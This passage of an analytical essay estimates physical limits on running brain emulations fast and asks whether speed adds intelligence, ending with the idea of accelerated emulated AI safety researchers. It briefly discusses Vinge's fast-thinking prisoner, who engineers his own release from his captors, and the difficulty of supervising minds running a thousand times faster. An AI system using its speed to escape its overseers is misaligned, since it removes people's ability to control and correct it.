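Finally, the time-scaling argument assumes that the hardware can reach the chosen value of s. Popular versions of the claim omit the physical limits on s. Signals take time to cross a computer, each step of a calculation takes time to finish, and the arithmetic releases heat that must be removed. The maximum s depends mostly on the hardware. In the largest data centre of 2026, a detailed brain model would run far slower than real time, while a simpler model on nearly perfect hardware might reach an s of several million.

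### Signals within one brain

The fastest nerve fibres carry impulses at about 100 metres a second, so an impulse needs about 1 ms to cross the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom use this delay to work out how far apart an emulation's processors can be. Light travels 300 km in 1 ms. At s = 1, processors more than 300 km apart would therefore add delays that the original brain does not have. At higher speeds a subjective millisecond lasts only 1/s milliseconds of outside time, so the greatest distance is

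L = 300/s km.

| s | Outside time for a 1 ms delay | Greatest distance at light speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ms | 300 km |
| 1,000 | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| 10,000 | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m |
| 1,000,000 | 1 nanosecond | 30 cm |

Spreading the processors over a larger area need not change what the emulated woman thinks, because a digital emulation can wait for late signals. But it would lower the maximum speedup, s, to 300 km divided by the computer's width. A computer 100 metres across could reach at most s = 3,000. One 10 cm across, about the size of a brain, could reach at most 3 million, which is the speed of light divided by the speed of the fastest nerve impulses.

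Real signals travel slower than light in empty space. In *Scales*, part of his book on a society of emulations, Hanson puts signals on circuit boards at about half the speed of light, which halves every distance in the table. Signals on long wires inside a chip can be much slower. Data may take about 16 nanoseconds to travel 40 mm across a large chip, which is 2.5 mm per nanosecond, or less than 1% of the speed of light. But many nerve fibres are slow too. An impulse at 0.5 metres a second, the bottom of Hanson's range, would take 200 ms to travel 10 cm. Engineers could therefore keep the regions joined by fast fibres close together and place the others farther apart.

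### Steps that have to follow one another

Engineers can speed up a step of the emulation by dividing its arithmetic among more processors. If the step requires W operations, and n processors each perform R operations a second, the arithmetic takes W/(nR) seconds. But part of each step is work that more processors cannot shorten. A neuron's new voltage depends on a sum of signals, and the processor cannot finish the sum until the last signal has arrived. If this part takes a time ℓ, the whole step takes

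δ = W/(nR) + ℓ.

The speedup s equals Δt/δ, where Δt is the brain time each step represents and δ is the time the machine takes to run that step. Each step includes a delay ℓ that adding processors can't shorten, so s can never exceed Δt/ℓ. Suppose Δt is 0.1 ms and ℓ is 1 microsecond. A machine that spends another microsecond per step on arithmetic runs at s = 50. If doubling the number of processors halves the arithmetic time, s rises to about 67, but no number of processors could raise it above 100.

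The steps of an emulation cannot be divided among processors to run at the same time, because each step starts from the state that the previous one produced. No processor can work on an emulated woman's Tuesday while others are still working on her Monday. Extra processors could run other emulations, but that would not make the first one faster.

Sandberg and Bostrom describe communication between processors as the main obstacle to dividing up a brain model. One simulation they review, with 22 million neurons, sped up in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but had an overhead of 23% at 8,192. Another team reduced the traffic by combining all impulses bound for the same destination into a single message. Such methods can reduce ℓ but cannot eliminate it.

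At a speedup of s = 1,000,000, an emulation with 10,000 steps per simulated second has 0.1 nanoseconds for each step. Light travels 3 cm in that time, and a 2 GHz processor completes a fifth of a clock cycle. Even if each step took one cycle, a 2 GHz machine could not exceed s = 200,000. If each step took 1,000 cycles, the limit would be s = 200.

A thousand cycles is a reasonable allowance. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* reports that on Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor released in 2020, one access to the second-level cache, which stores data on the chip, takes 200 to 350 cycles. The chip needs about 4.5 microseconds to perform any matrix multiplication, and about 100 microseconds to perform one efficiently. If every 0.1 ms step required one such multiplication, s could not exceed 22, or 1 if the chip had to work efficiently. Chips that respond faster would raise these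 limits, but using more A100s would not.

Longer time steps would also raise the speed limits. For a spiking model, the roadmap assumes only 1,000 steps per simulated second, which makes every limit ten times higher but firing times less precise. Some programs skip straight from one impulse to the next. This saves little time in a brain-sized network, because a neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one impulse a second gets a new signal every 0.1 ms on average. Analogue circuits avoid steps altogether, and the BrainScaleS machines already run small networks at s = 1,000 to 10,000, but their signals still have to cross the machine in time.

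### Arithmetic and electricity

At s = 1, the roadmap's figures are 10¹⁸ operations per second for a spiking brain and 10²² for one with electrophysiology. Both rise in proportion to s.

These estimates date from 2008 and are very uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom also collect other estimates, which range from 10¹² operations per second, scaled up from the retina, to 10²⁸, on the assumption that tiny structural tubes inside cells also compute. We can get a newer estimate by multiplying Zanichelli and colleagues' 0.3 million to 4 million operations per second for a mouse neuron by the roadmap's 100 billion human neurons. The result is 3 × 10¹⁶ to 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is 2.5 to 33 times less than the roadmap's figure for a spiking model. It is probably too low, since human neurons tend to have more synapses than mouse neurons.

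Today's largest computers are just about fast enough for the spiking model. TOP500 (2026), which ranks the world's supercomputers, lists China's LineShine as the fastest, with 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on its main benchmark. If an emulation used the machine as efficiently as that benchmark does, a spiking brain would run at s = 2.2 and an electrophysiological one at about 1/4,500 of natural speed. But the main benchmark consists of dense calculations that suit processors well. On a second benchmark, which puts more strain on memory and communication, LineShine reaches only 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundredth as many. A brain model sends a lot of traffic between processors, so the actual s for a spiking brain on LineShine could be much lower than 2.2.

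Electricity becomes a problem soon afterwards. According to TOP500, the most efficient supercomputer in June 2026 was KAIROS, in Toulouse, which performed 73.28 billion operations per second per watt. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that it kept its lead in November. At that efficiency, a spiking emulation would need 13.6 megawatts (MW) at s = 1, while a living brain uses about 20 watts.

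| s | Spiking model: operations per second | Power | Electrophysiology: operations per second | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10¹⁸ | 13.6 MW | 10²² | 136 GW |
| 1,000 | 10²¹ | 13.6 GW | 10²⁵ | 136 TW |
| 10,000 | 10²² | 136 GW | 10²⁶ | 1,360 TW |
| 1,000,000 | 10²⁴ | 13.6 TW | 10²⁸ | 136,000 TW |

(A gigawatt, GW, is 1,000 MW, and a terawatt, TW, is 1,000 GW.)

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest AI data centre in November 2026, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, can supply its computers with about 1,037 MW, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. That would run one spiking emulation at s = 76, but an emulation that includes electrophysiology at only about 1/130 of natural speed. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, enough to run one spiking emulation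 at s = 166. Running one at s = 1,000 would take 87% of the 15.7 GW that Epoch AI counts across 99 AI data centres.

These figures could be too pessimistic, because the benchmark behind them uses 64-bit numbers, and the cortex model still gave good results with 16-bit synaptic strengths. The newer estimate of the brain's demand would also allow New Carlisle to reach an s between about 190 and 2,500. The figures could equally be too optimistic, because they assume the machine uses no extra energy to move impulses between processors.

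### Heat in a small space

The limits on distance and energy are harder to satisfy together than separately, because a faster emulation needs more power in a smaller computer. Suppose engineers pack the whole machine into a ball 300/s km across and cool it with water that warms by 50 °C as it passes through. At s = 1,000, the ball is 300 metres across and gives off 13.6 GW. Carrying that heat away takes 65 cubic metres of water a second, which would flow through the ball at only about a millimetre a second if it filled the whole cross-section.

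Power grows in proportion to s, while the cross-section shrinks in proportion to s², so the water's speed must grow in proportion to s³. At s = 10,000 it is about 0.9 metres a second, which seems possible, though the processors would still have to fit in the same space as the water. At s = 100,000 it is about 900 metres a second, well above the speed of sound in air. At 2026 efficiency, the cooling limit for a spiking emulation therefore lies somewhere above s = 10,000, even with enough electricity. An electrophysiological emulation produces 10,000 times as much heat, so water moving at 0.9 metres a second allows an s of only about 500.

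More efficient processors would raise this limit, but by much less than the gain in efficiency. To run ten times as fast with the same flow of water, the emulation would need processors that use a thousandth of the energy per operation.

### The ultimate limits

Engineers can improve efficiency a long way before they reach a physical limit. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that a computer must release a minimum amount of heat whenever it erases a bit. An ordinary logic gate, for example, takes in two bits and gives out one, so nobody can work out from the output exactly what went in. The lost information ends up as disorder in the surroundings, in the form of heat. As Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, states the rule, erasing one bit at temperature T releases at least

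kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. KAIROS uses 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, nearly five billion times as much. Since one operation on 64-bit numbers erases many bits, it is fairer to allow at least 64 per operation, which still leaves KAIROS about 70 million times above the minimum.

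A machine operating at that minimum could run the spiking model at s = 1 on 0.18 watts, less than a hundredth of what a brain uses. At s = 1,000,000 it would need 184 kilowatts, and New Carlisle's electricity would be enough for an s of more than five billion. However, water flowing at about a metre a second could remove the heat from the ball only up to an s of about 4 million.

Sandberg considers two ways around Landauer's minimum. Cooling the computer to 3 kelvin would lower the minimum a hundredfold, but the refrigeration would use energy. The other way is reversible computing, in which the machine erases nothing and can run each calculation backwards to recover its inputs. But reversible circuits waste the least energy when they run slowly. Engineers could compensate by using more circuits, but these would take up more room, and slow circuits lengthen the part of each step that adding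 processors cannot shorten. Reversible computing therefore suits a large population of moderately fast emulations better than a single emulation running at the highest possible speed.

A physical system's energy also limits how fast it can change. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed that a system with energy E above its lowest level needs at least h/4E seconds to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it, where h is Planck's constant. One joule therefore allows at most about 6 × 10³³ such changes a second. The system must contain this energy but need not turn it into heat.

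In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this bound to a one-kilogram computer. If all of its mass were available as energy, it could perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Sandberg cites Lloyd's lower figure of 10⁴⁰ for a kilogram of matter that stores bits in single atoms and processes them through electromagnetic forces. These are elementary operations on bits, but the figure is still more than 10²¹ times the number of floating-point operations that all of LineShine performs a second.

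Most of those operations happen in parallel, so dividing 10⁴⁰ by 10¹⁸ does not give a possible value of s. The time a single change takes is more relevant. A change with an energy of one electronvolt, typical of a chemical bond, takes at least 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. If each 0.1 ms step of the emulation needed 100 such changes in a row, s could not exceed about a billion.

At that speed the signal-delay limit would confine the computer to a ball 0.3 mm across. A ball of solid silicon that size would have only about 700 atoms for each of the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses to store the synapse's 64 bits and do its arithmetic. At s = 10 billion there would be less than one atom per synapse, so no ordinary matter could run a human brain model that fast, however much energy was available.

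| Constraint | Hardware assumed | Highest s, spiking model |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Largest AI data centre of 2026, at the efficiency of KAIROS | 76 |
| Sequential steps | 2 GHz processors, 1,000 cycles per 0.1 ms step | 200 |
| Sequential steps | 2 GHz processors, one cycle per 0.1 ms step | 200,000 |
| Signal delay | Computer 100 m across, links at light speed | 3,000 |
| Signal delay | Computer 10 cm across, links at light speed | 3 million |
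| Heat | Efficiency of KAIROS, water at about 1 m per second | 10,000 |
| Heat | Landauer's minimum, same cooling | 4 million |
| Rate of change | One electronvolt, 100 changes per 0.1 ms step | 1 billion |

An emulation can run no faster than the lowest limit that applies to its machine. On 2026 hardware, that limit is below 100 times human speed, even for the simpler model. A speedup of 10,000, which Bostrom uses in his examples, breaks no physical law but would require much faster steps and far more electricity than any single site now has. A speedup of a million would require nearly perfect hardware packed into a space smaller than a beach ball.

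### What speed would cost

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range, up to at least a million times human speed. The brain's neurons are slow and work in parallel, so engineers can keep raising the speed by giving each processor fewer neurons to update. Within this range, a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed. At KAIROS's efficiency and an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one subjective hour would cost about $1,100. At s = 76, the emulated woman would live 76 subjective hours in each outside hour, and the electricity for that outside hour would cost about $83,000.

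*Scales* calls the top of this range the "top cheap" speed. Above it, cost rises faster than speed, until no amount of money would buy more speed. One reason is that each processor eventually has so few neurons that adding more processors saves almost no time. Engineers then have to make each processor faster, which usually means raising its voltage. The energy per operation grows with the square of the voltage. If the voltage had to double along with the clock rate, each subjective hour would take four times as much energy, and the power would rise eightfold.

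Hanson's estimate of a million is based on the fastest circuits known. A real neuron takes at least 20 ms to react, whereas the fastest electronic circuits can switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program could work out whether a neuron fires in 10,000 of these switching times, it would take 15 nanoseconds, over a million times faster than the neuron. But a processor's clock is much slower than its fastest switch, because a signal has to pass through many switches in a row in each cycle. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 GHz according to TOP500, so 10,000 cycles take 6.5 microseconds, which gives a speedup s of about 3,100. Even that would leave the program only 50 cycles for each 0.1 ms step of the neuron's activity, since 20 ms contains 200 such steps. Hanson adds that the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling are expensive, which they are on present figures.

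Whether the first emulations could run fast depends on which of the required technologies arrives last. Sandberg simulated 100,000 possible histories of brain emulation, using his own guesses about progress in computing, scanning and neuroscience. Computing power was the last obstacle in 56% of them. In these histories, a million dollars' worth of hardware could run at most one emulation at natural speed when emulation first became possible. In many others, computers had improved for decades while scientists were still learning to scan brains or interpret the scans. The same million dollars could then run thousands of emulations, or one at thousands of times natural speed if its calculations could be divided finely enough. Sandberg warns that his results depend heavily on his guesses.

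### How close fast minds would have to live

Signal delays affect conversation as well as thought. Hanson calculates that minds at s = 1,000 can meet comfortably in virtual reality only if they are within about 15 km of each other, because the delay must stay shorter than their reaction time. Light makes the round trip over 15 km in 0.1 ms, which is a tenth of a second to them. The maximum distance is inversely proportional to speed, so it falls to 1.5 km at s = 10,000 and 15 metres at s = 1,000,000. These distances are 50 times those allowed for signals within a single brain, because people tolerate a delay of 100 ms in conversation, but a fast fibre in the brain has no room for even 1 ms of extra delay.

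Hanson therefore expects emulations to crowd into a few dense cities, where minds slower than s = 1,000 could meet anyone in virtual reality without moving their hardware. Faster minds would tend to live near the centre, although he thinks the very fastest might often be on the outskirts. The density would make cooling harder, so he sets aside about half of a city's volume for pipes. He also expects speeds to cluster at a few standard values, each about eight times the one below, with s = 1,000 as the typical speed.

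An emulated woman in London running at s = 1,000 would wait at least 37 subjective seconds for a reply from New York, even if her friend there ran at the same speed and answered at once. At s = 1,000,000, she would wait more than ten subjective hours.

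## How much intelligence speed adds

Suppose engineers overcome the physical limits and run the emulated woman at s = 1,000,000. If the time-scaling argument is sound, she has the same ideas in a closed virtual world that she would have had at s = 1. Bostrom would still call her a speed superintelligence, because he requires only that she do what a human intellect can do, much faster. It is harder to say whether she is more intelligent than she was before.

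Hutter asks whether the faster of two programs with identical behaviour is more intelligent. He leaves the question open but argues that more computing speed does not necessarily mean more intelligence. He also considers whether intelligence has an upper limit, as it does in a game with a perfect strategy. Minds at that limit could differ only in speed and information. If people were not too far below it, they could record a fast virtual society, play the recording in slow motion and understand what was happening.

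An emulated human passes this slow-motion test whether or not intelligence has a limit. If a recording of her day were slowed down a million times, it would show a person at a desk having human ideas. A human viewer might not understand the ideas of a mind of much higher quality at any playback speed.

Hutter defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By that definition, the value of speed depends on whether the environment limits the time available. In a one-hour exam timed by an outside clock, s = 10 would give the woman ten subjective hours, and she would probably score higher. In an exam with no time limit, she would get the same score as at normal speed but finish sooner.

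### Vinge's dog

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calls a mind that merely thinks faster than people "weakly superhuman", but he thinks it could still be dangerous. He imagines a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his captors, and expects that within some years of subjective time the prisoner could devise helpful advice that would incidentally set him free. Three years for the prisoner would be about 95 seconds for the captors.

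Vinge thinks strong superhumanity would be something more profound than a human mind running at high speed. He asks whether a dog's mind, run very fast on a computer, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. He evidently doubts it, though he allows that a cleverly rewired dog mind might be different.

More time would not help a dog learn algebra. A ten-year-old dog has made no more progress towards it than a two-year-old one. Dogs have no language in which to state a problem and no way to write down a result. By the time-scaling argument, an emulated dog that would spend a thousand years chasing virtual sticks at s = 1 would chase the same sticks in just under nine hours at s = 1,000,000.

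### Unlimited time and paper

Unlike a dog, a person with a pencil and enough paper and time can follow any exact set of instructions, and can therefore carry out any computation that a digital computer can. Alan Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating in this way. This ability might support the claim that speed adds intelligence. If a greater mind is itself a computation, a person could work through its program by hand, and enough speed would give that person the greater mind's abilities.

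To write down the state of one human-sized mind, with 64 bits for each of a brain's 10¹⁵ synapses, she would need about 2.7 trillion pages, a stack some 270,000 km high. Virtual paper takes up only computer memory, but the calculation would still be slow. A spiking model needs 10¹⁸ operations to produce one second of the greater mind's thought. If she did one operation each subjective second, this would take her 32,000 outside years at s = 1,000,000.

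She would also make mistakes. Suppose she slips once in a million steps, so p = 10⁻⁶, and a single slip ruins the result. Her chance of completing n steps correctly is

(1 − p)ⁿ,

which is 37% for a million steps but only 0.005% for ten million. She could do every step three times and accept any answer that came up at least twice. If her slips were independent, the chance of a wrong step would fall to about 3p², and she would complete ten million steps correctly 99.997% of the time. Extra speed would pay for the checking. It would not protect her from a misunderstanding that led her to make the same mistake three times.

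She also would not have to understand what she was calculating. Someone who works through a chess program by hand plays its moves without knowing why they are good. Because Bostrom defines superintelligence by what a system can do, the woman and her paper together might qualify as superintelligent, but the new ability would come from the program. She could have played the same moves at s = 1 if she had enough time.

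Finding the program is harder. She could test every possible one, but there are 2ⁿ programs of n bits, so running a thousand times faster only lets her search programs ten bits longer in the same time. Chess has the same problem. Hutter points out that a player could in theory play perfectly by following every line to the end of the game. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking one half-move (a move by one player) further ahead takes about 30 times the work.

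| Task | Growth of the work | Gain at s = 1,000 | Gain at s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading n reports | n | 1,000 times as many | 1,000,000 times as many |
| Comparing every pair of n reports | n² | 32 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
| Searching n half-moves ahead in chess | 30ⁿ | 2 half-moves | 4 half-moves |
| Testing every program of n bits | 2ⁿ | 10 bits | 20 bits |

Good game players and good scientists avoid exhaustive search by seeing which possibilities deserve attention. That skill depends on the quality of a mind, and a uniform speedup doesn't improve it. Speed helps most with problems that the mind already knows how to approach.

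She might still use her time to become a better thinker. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom distinguishes the direct reach of a superintelligence from its indirect reach. Superintelligences based on speed, numbers or quality are directly suited to different tasks, but each form could eventually lead to the others. How easily she could improve herself would depend on how engineers had built her emulation.

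Steven Byrnes (2023), in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, contrasts two kinds of source code. If engineers copy a brain without understanding it, the code is an enormous list of neurons and their connecting synapses. If they first work out how the brain learns, the code has recognisable parts with names such as "value function", and the scan supplies the data of one person's life. An emulated researcher studying her own code would know where to begin if it had these labelled parts. If it were only a list of neurons and synapses, she would have to do much of the neuroscience herself, although she could experiment on emulated brains that ran as fast as her own.

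### Tiredness at a million times human speed

If uniform acceleration leaves a mind's output unchanged, as the time-scaling argument holds, it also preserves the mind's weaknesses, such as tiredness, lapses of attention and bad weeks. At s = 1,000,000, the woman is ready for bed 58 milliseconds after she gets up, and then sleeps for 29 milliseconds. She may forget the name of somebody she hasn't thought about for a year of her time, or 32 seconds of outside time.

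Bostrom's millennium of intellectual work in one working day would include about 333 years of sleep. A thousand years of ordinary research would include as much, so the sleep is not in itself an objection. But no single person has ever done a thousand years of research. At s = 1,000,000, a fifty-year career takes 26 minutes, so one mind would go through nearly twenty careers in a row that day. Nobody knows what a human mind would be like after even two centuries.

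Vinge expects a weakly superhuman mind to burn out in a few weeks of outside time. That estimate seems generous at the speed in his prison example, where three weeks are about 57,000 subjective years. At s = 1,000, three weeks are about 57 subjective years, which is closer to a working life.

Engineers could leave the ageing of cells out of the model, so that the emulated woman's brain never deteriorated. Her output would then differ from what the biological original would have produced. This would not prevent any mental ageing that comes from experience. If she found new methods hard to adopt because she had used the old ones for eighty years, engineers could not delete the habit without deleting some of what she had learned.

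She would also lose touch with the outside world. A large library could supply the roughly 365,000 books she would read in a millennium at one a day, but she would have almost nothing that people outside had written since that morning. Companions running at the same speed could supply new ideas, though after a few centuries they would have little new to tell one another.

Copying offers a way to avoid fatigue. Engineers could save the woman's state on a morning when she was well rested, run it for eight subjective hours, keep her notes and start again from the saved state. If each copy spent two of its eight hours reading the notes, three copies working in succession would do 18 hours of fresh work in one subjective day, where one person might manage eight.

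This would work well for checking a long proof, but much less well for a problem that takes months to absorb, because every copy starts from the same saved state and notes cannot convey everything. If each copy instead worked for ten years and spent the first year catching up, the handover would take only a tenth of the time, but the copies would again have time to grow tired and set in their ways. They would also share the blind spots of the woman they were copied from. Each copy is also a person, and may not agree to stop at the end of her shift.

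### Work that has to happen outside

Even a mind that never tired would have to wait for work that happens in the physical world. Let w be the share of a project's time that such work takes when people do the project at natural speed. If the rest is thought, which speeds up by a factor of s, the whole project speeds up by

G = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s).

Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. Suppose a ten-year project consists of one year of physical experiments and nine years of thought, so that w, the share that faster thought can't shorten, is 10%. If thought runs ten times as fast (s = 10), it takes 0.9 years and the project takes 1.9, which is 5.3 times as fast overall. At s = 1,000, the thought takes just over three days, but the experiments still take a year. However large s becomes, the overall speedup stays below 1/w, which is ten in this example.

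| Share of outside work, w | Gain at s = 10 | Gain at s = 1,000 | Gain at s = 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 99.99 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The project becomes much longer for the woman. At s = 1,000, she spends nine subjective years thinking and a thousand waiting, unless engineers pause her during the experiments. If she stays running during a test that takes a week in the outside world, she waits 19 subjective years for the result and may forget why she wanted it.

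In *Thinkism* (2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that a superhuman AI would not transform the world almost overnight, because experiments are slow. He imagines that one appears in 2045 and says "not much" would happen the next day. In the scenario he rejects, the AI works out within hours how artificial proteins fold, orders some from laboratories by email, and two days later receives the ingredients for a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

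Kelly calls the assumption that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism". He argues that no intelligence could discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because much of the necessary data does not exist yet. Most experiments on living things take days, months or years, and nobody can speed up a cell's metabolism. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

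This is a good argument against instant results, but "not much" understates the possible speedup. With w at 10%, a century of science would take a little over ten years. Kelly himself hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly, and expects it to ask questions that no human would.

### Replacing experiments with thought

The share w is not fixed, and fast minds could try to reduce it by choosing better experiments. Suppose exactly one of a million possible explanations for a disease is right. Testing them one at a time would take half a million experiments on average. If each experiment had a yes-or-no result that ruled out half of the remaining explanations, twenty would be enough, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

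The woman could spend subjective years designing those twenty experiments, but she still couldn't guarantee an answer with fewer, because each result gives at most one bit of information. If each experiment takes a month, doing them in sequence takes 20 months. If she can plan them all in advance, laboratories can run them side by side, but she still has to wait a month. This is the ideal case, since real experiments are noisier and rarely divide the possibilities so neatly.

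She could also replace some experiments with simulations. Kelly accepts that researchers will be able to simulate cells at many times their natural speed, but adds that they will have to check the simulations against real cells, which can't be sped up. Protein folding, which he mentioned as part of the scenario, gives some support to both sides. Since 2020 the program AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of many natural proteins well enough to spare researchers long laboratory work, but it was trained on shapes that experimenters had spent decades measuring. Once a simulation has passed its tests, researchers can use it for many similar questions without repeating all the tests each time.

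w varies greatly between fields. A mathematician may need almost nothing from outside, while a doctor studying a treatment has to wait for patients to recover. Software research falls between the two, because a program that takes a week to run on an ordinary computer still takes a week of outside time when the programmer is an emulation. Officials who must approve a result add to the delay unless they are also emulations.

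Some commenters on *Superintelligence 5* doubt that more thinking produces much science. One counted significant advances on four lists and found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. He guesses that the number of scientists grew about as much, which would leave the total number of advances roughly constant. He blames limited attention, since researchers can read only a small part of what their colleagues publish.

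Another explanation is that earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. A commenter who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, recalls that the first experiments needed little more than the sheet, something to put it on and a few wires. Some years later, a publishable experiment could require stacking flawless layers of different materials and wiring them without a short circuit.

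These informal remarks concern the number of scientists, which has different effects from their speed. If attention is the bottleneck, a uniform speedup relieves it, because a faster scientist both reads and writes more papers per outside year. If discoveries are getting harder, a closed community of mathematicians at s = 1,000 would meet the same difficulties in the same order, but would get through a thousand years of slowing progress in one outside year.

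### The proposal to accelerate AI safety researchers

Some researchers have suggested using fast emulations to make advanced AI safer. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting in Oxfordshire where about thirty specialists considered whether emulations could arrive early enough to help. They hoped that minds copied from human brains would share human values. According to the report, the strategy depends on advanced AI not arriving very soon, on a concerted effort speeding up emulation significantly, and on that effort not creating other dangers.

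David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, presented a plan there for emulating human brains. He later discussed it with Sandberg and the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart in an online dialogue, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* In the introduction, the organiser wrote that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, might go faster because engineers could run emulated researchers faster without having to make them more productive. OpenAI was then proposing to automate such research with AI, but the organiser thought that people might have better grounds to trust an emulated human than a language model. At s = 1,000, a hundred subjective years of research would take 36.5 days.

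One doubt is whether emulations would arrive before dangerous AI. Dalrymple thought his plan might produce emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. At the workshop, Thiergart said she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Foresight Institute reported that Sandberg, who gave a talk there called "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?", was optimistic about collaboration between fields but cautious about the technical and ethical difficulties.

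Kelly's objection applies to building the emulations too. According to the dialogue, the main steps that AI assistants could not easily speed up are constructing equipment, running experiments and working out what researchers have overlooked. It gives an estimate that scanning a human brain in ten years with light microscopes would take about 600,000 of them, at a cost of $120 billion. X-ray imaging might need only $3 billion of equipment, but would reveal much less about which proteins each synapse contains.

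Dalrymple raised a more damaging doubt in the comments, where he wrote that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. At s = 1,000, a researcher emulated this way would live almost 42 subjective days in an outside hour, but she would know no more at the end than at the start.

The commenters disagree about how much it matters whether an emulation can form new lasting memories. One suspects that a mathematics prizewinner emulated just before an exam would do about as well without forming them. Another replies that most of his learning happened in the months of practice before the exam. This commenter argues that an emulation of the physicist Ed Witten that could not learn would still know a great deal of string theory, but could not write groundbreaking papers as the real Witten can.

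Dalrymple thinks short-lived thinking might be enough if people can break hard problems into small pieces that a fresh mind can solve separately, an idea called factored cognition. He is very unsure whether hard problems can be broken up this way. Even if the memory problem were solved, he doubts that emulations would save the world, which is partly why he has stopped pursuing the plan.

Participants in the same comments disagree sharply about speed and quality. One thinks that a community of ordinary alignment researchers could probably solve the problem in a hundred years, if it has a solution. Another expects them to choose a plausible but wrong answer and get everyone killed. Running the community faster would bring either outcome sooner. More time would let the researchers catch random errors, but not necessarily a shared error of judgement, just as someone who misunderstands a rule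 can check a calculation three times without finding the mistake.

Somebody would also have to supervise the emulated researchers. If they ran at s = 1,000, a supervisor at natural speed who took a ten-minute break would leave them unobserved for almost a subjective week, a situation close to Vinge's prison. The supervisor might trust them because they began as particular people, but one commenter doubts that volunteers, or imperfect copies of them, would be reliable.

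The figure of 36.5 days also depends on the research needing nothing from outside. The commenter who doubts the volunteers suspects that people might ignore a useful result, and persuading them would take outside time. Researchers would presumably have to test their ideas on real AI systems too. If such tests took 10% of a hundred-year programme, the programme would last at least ten outside years however fast the researchers ran, so one that began in 2040 could not finish before 2050.
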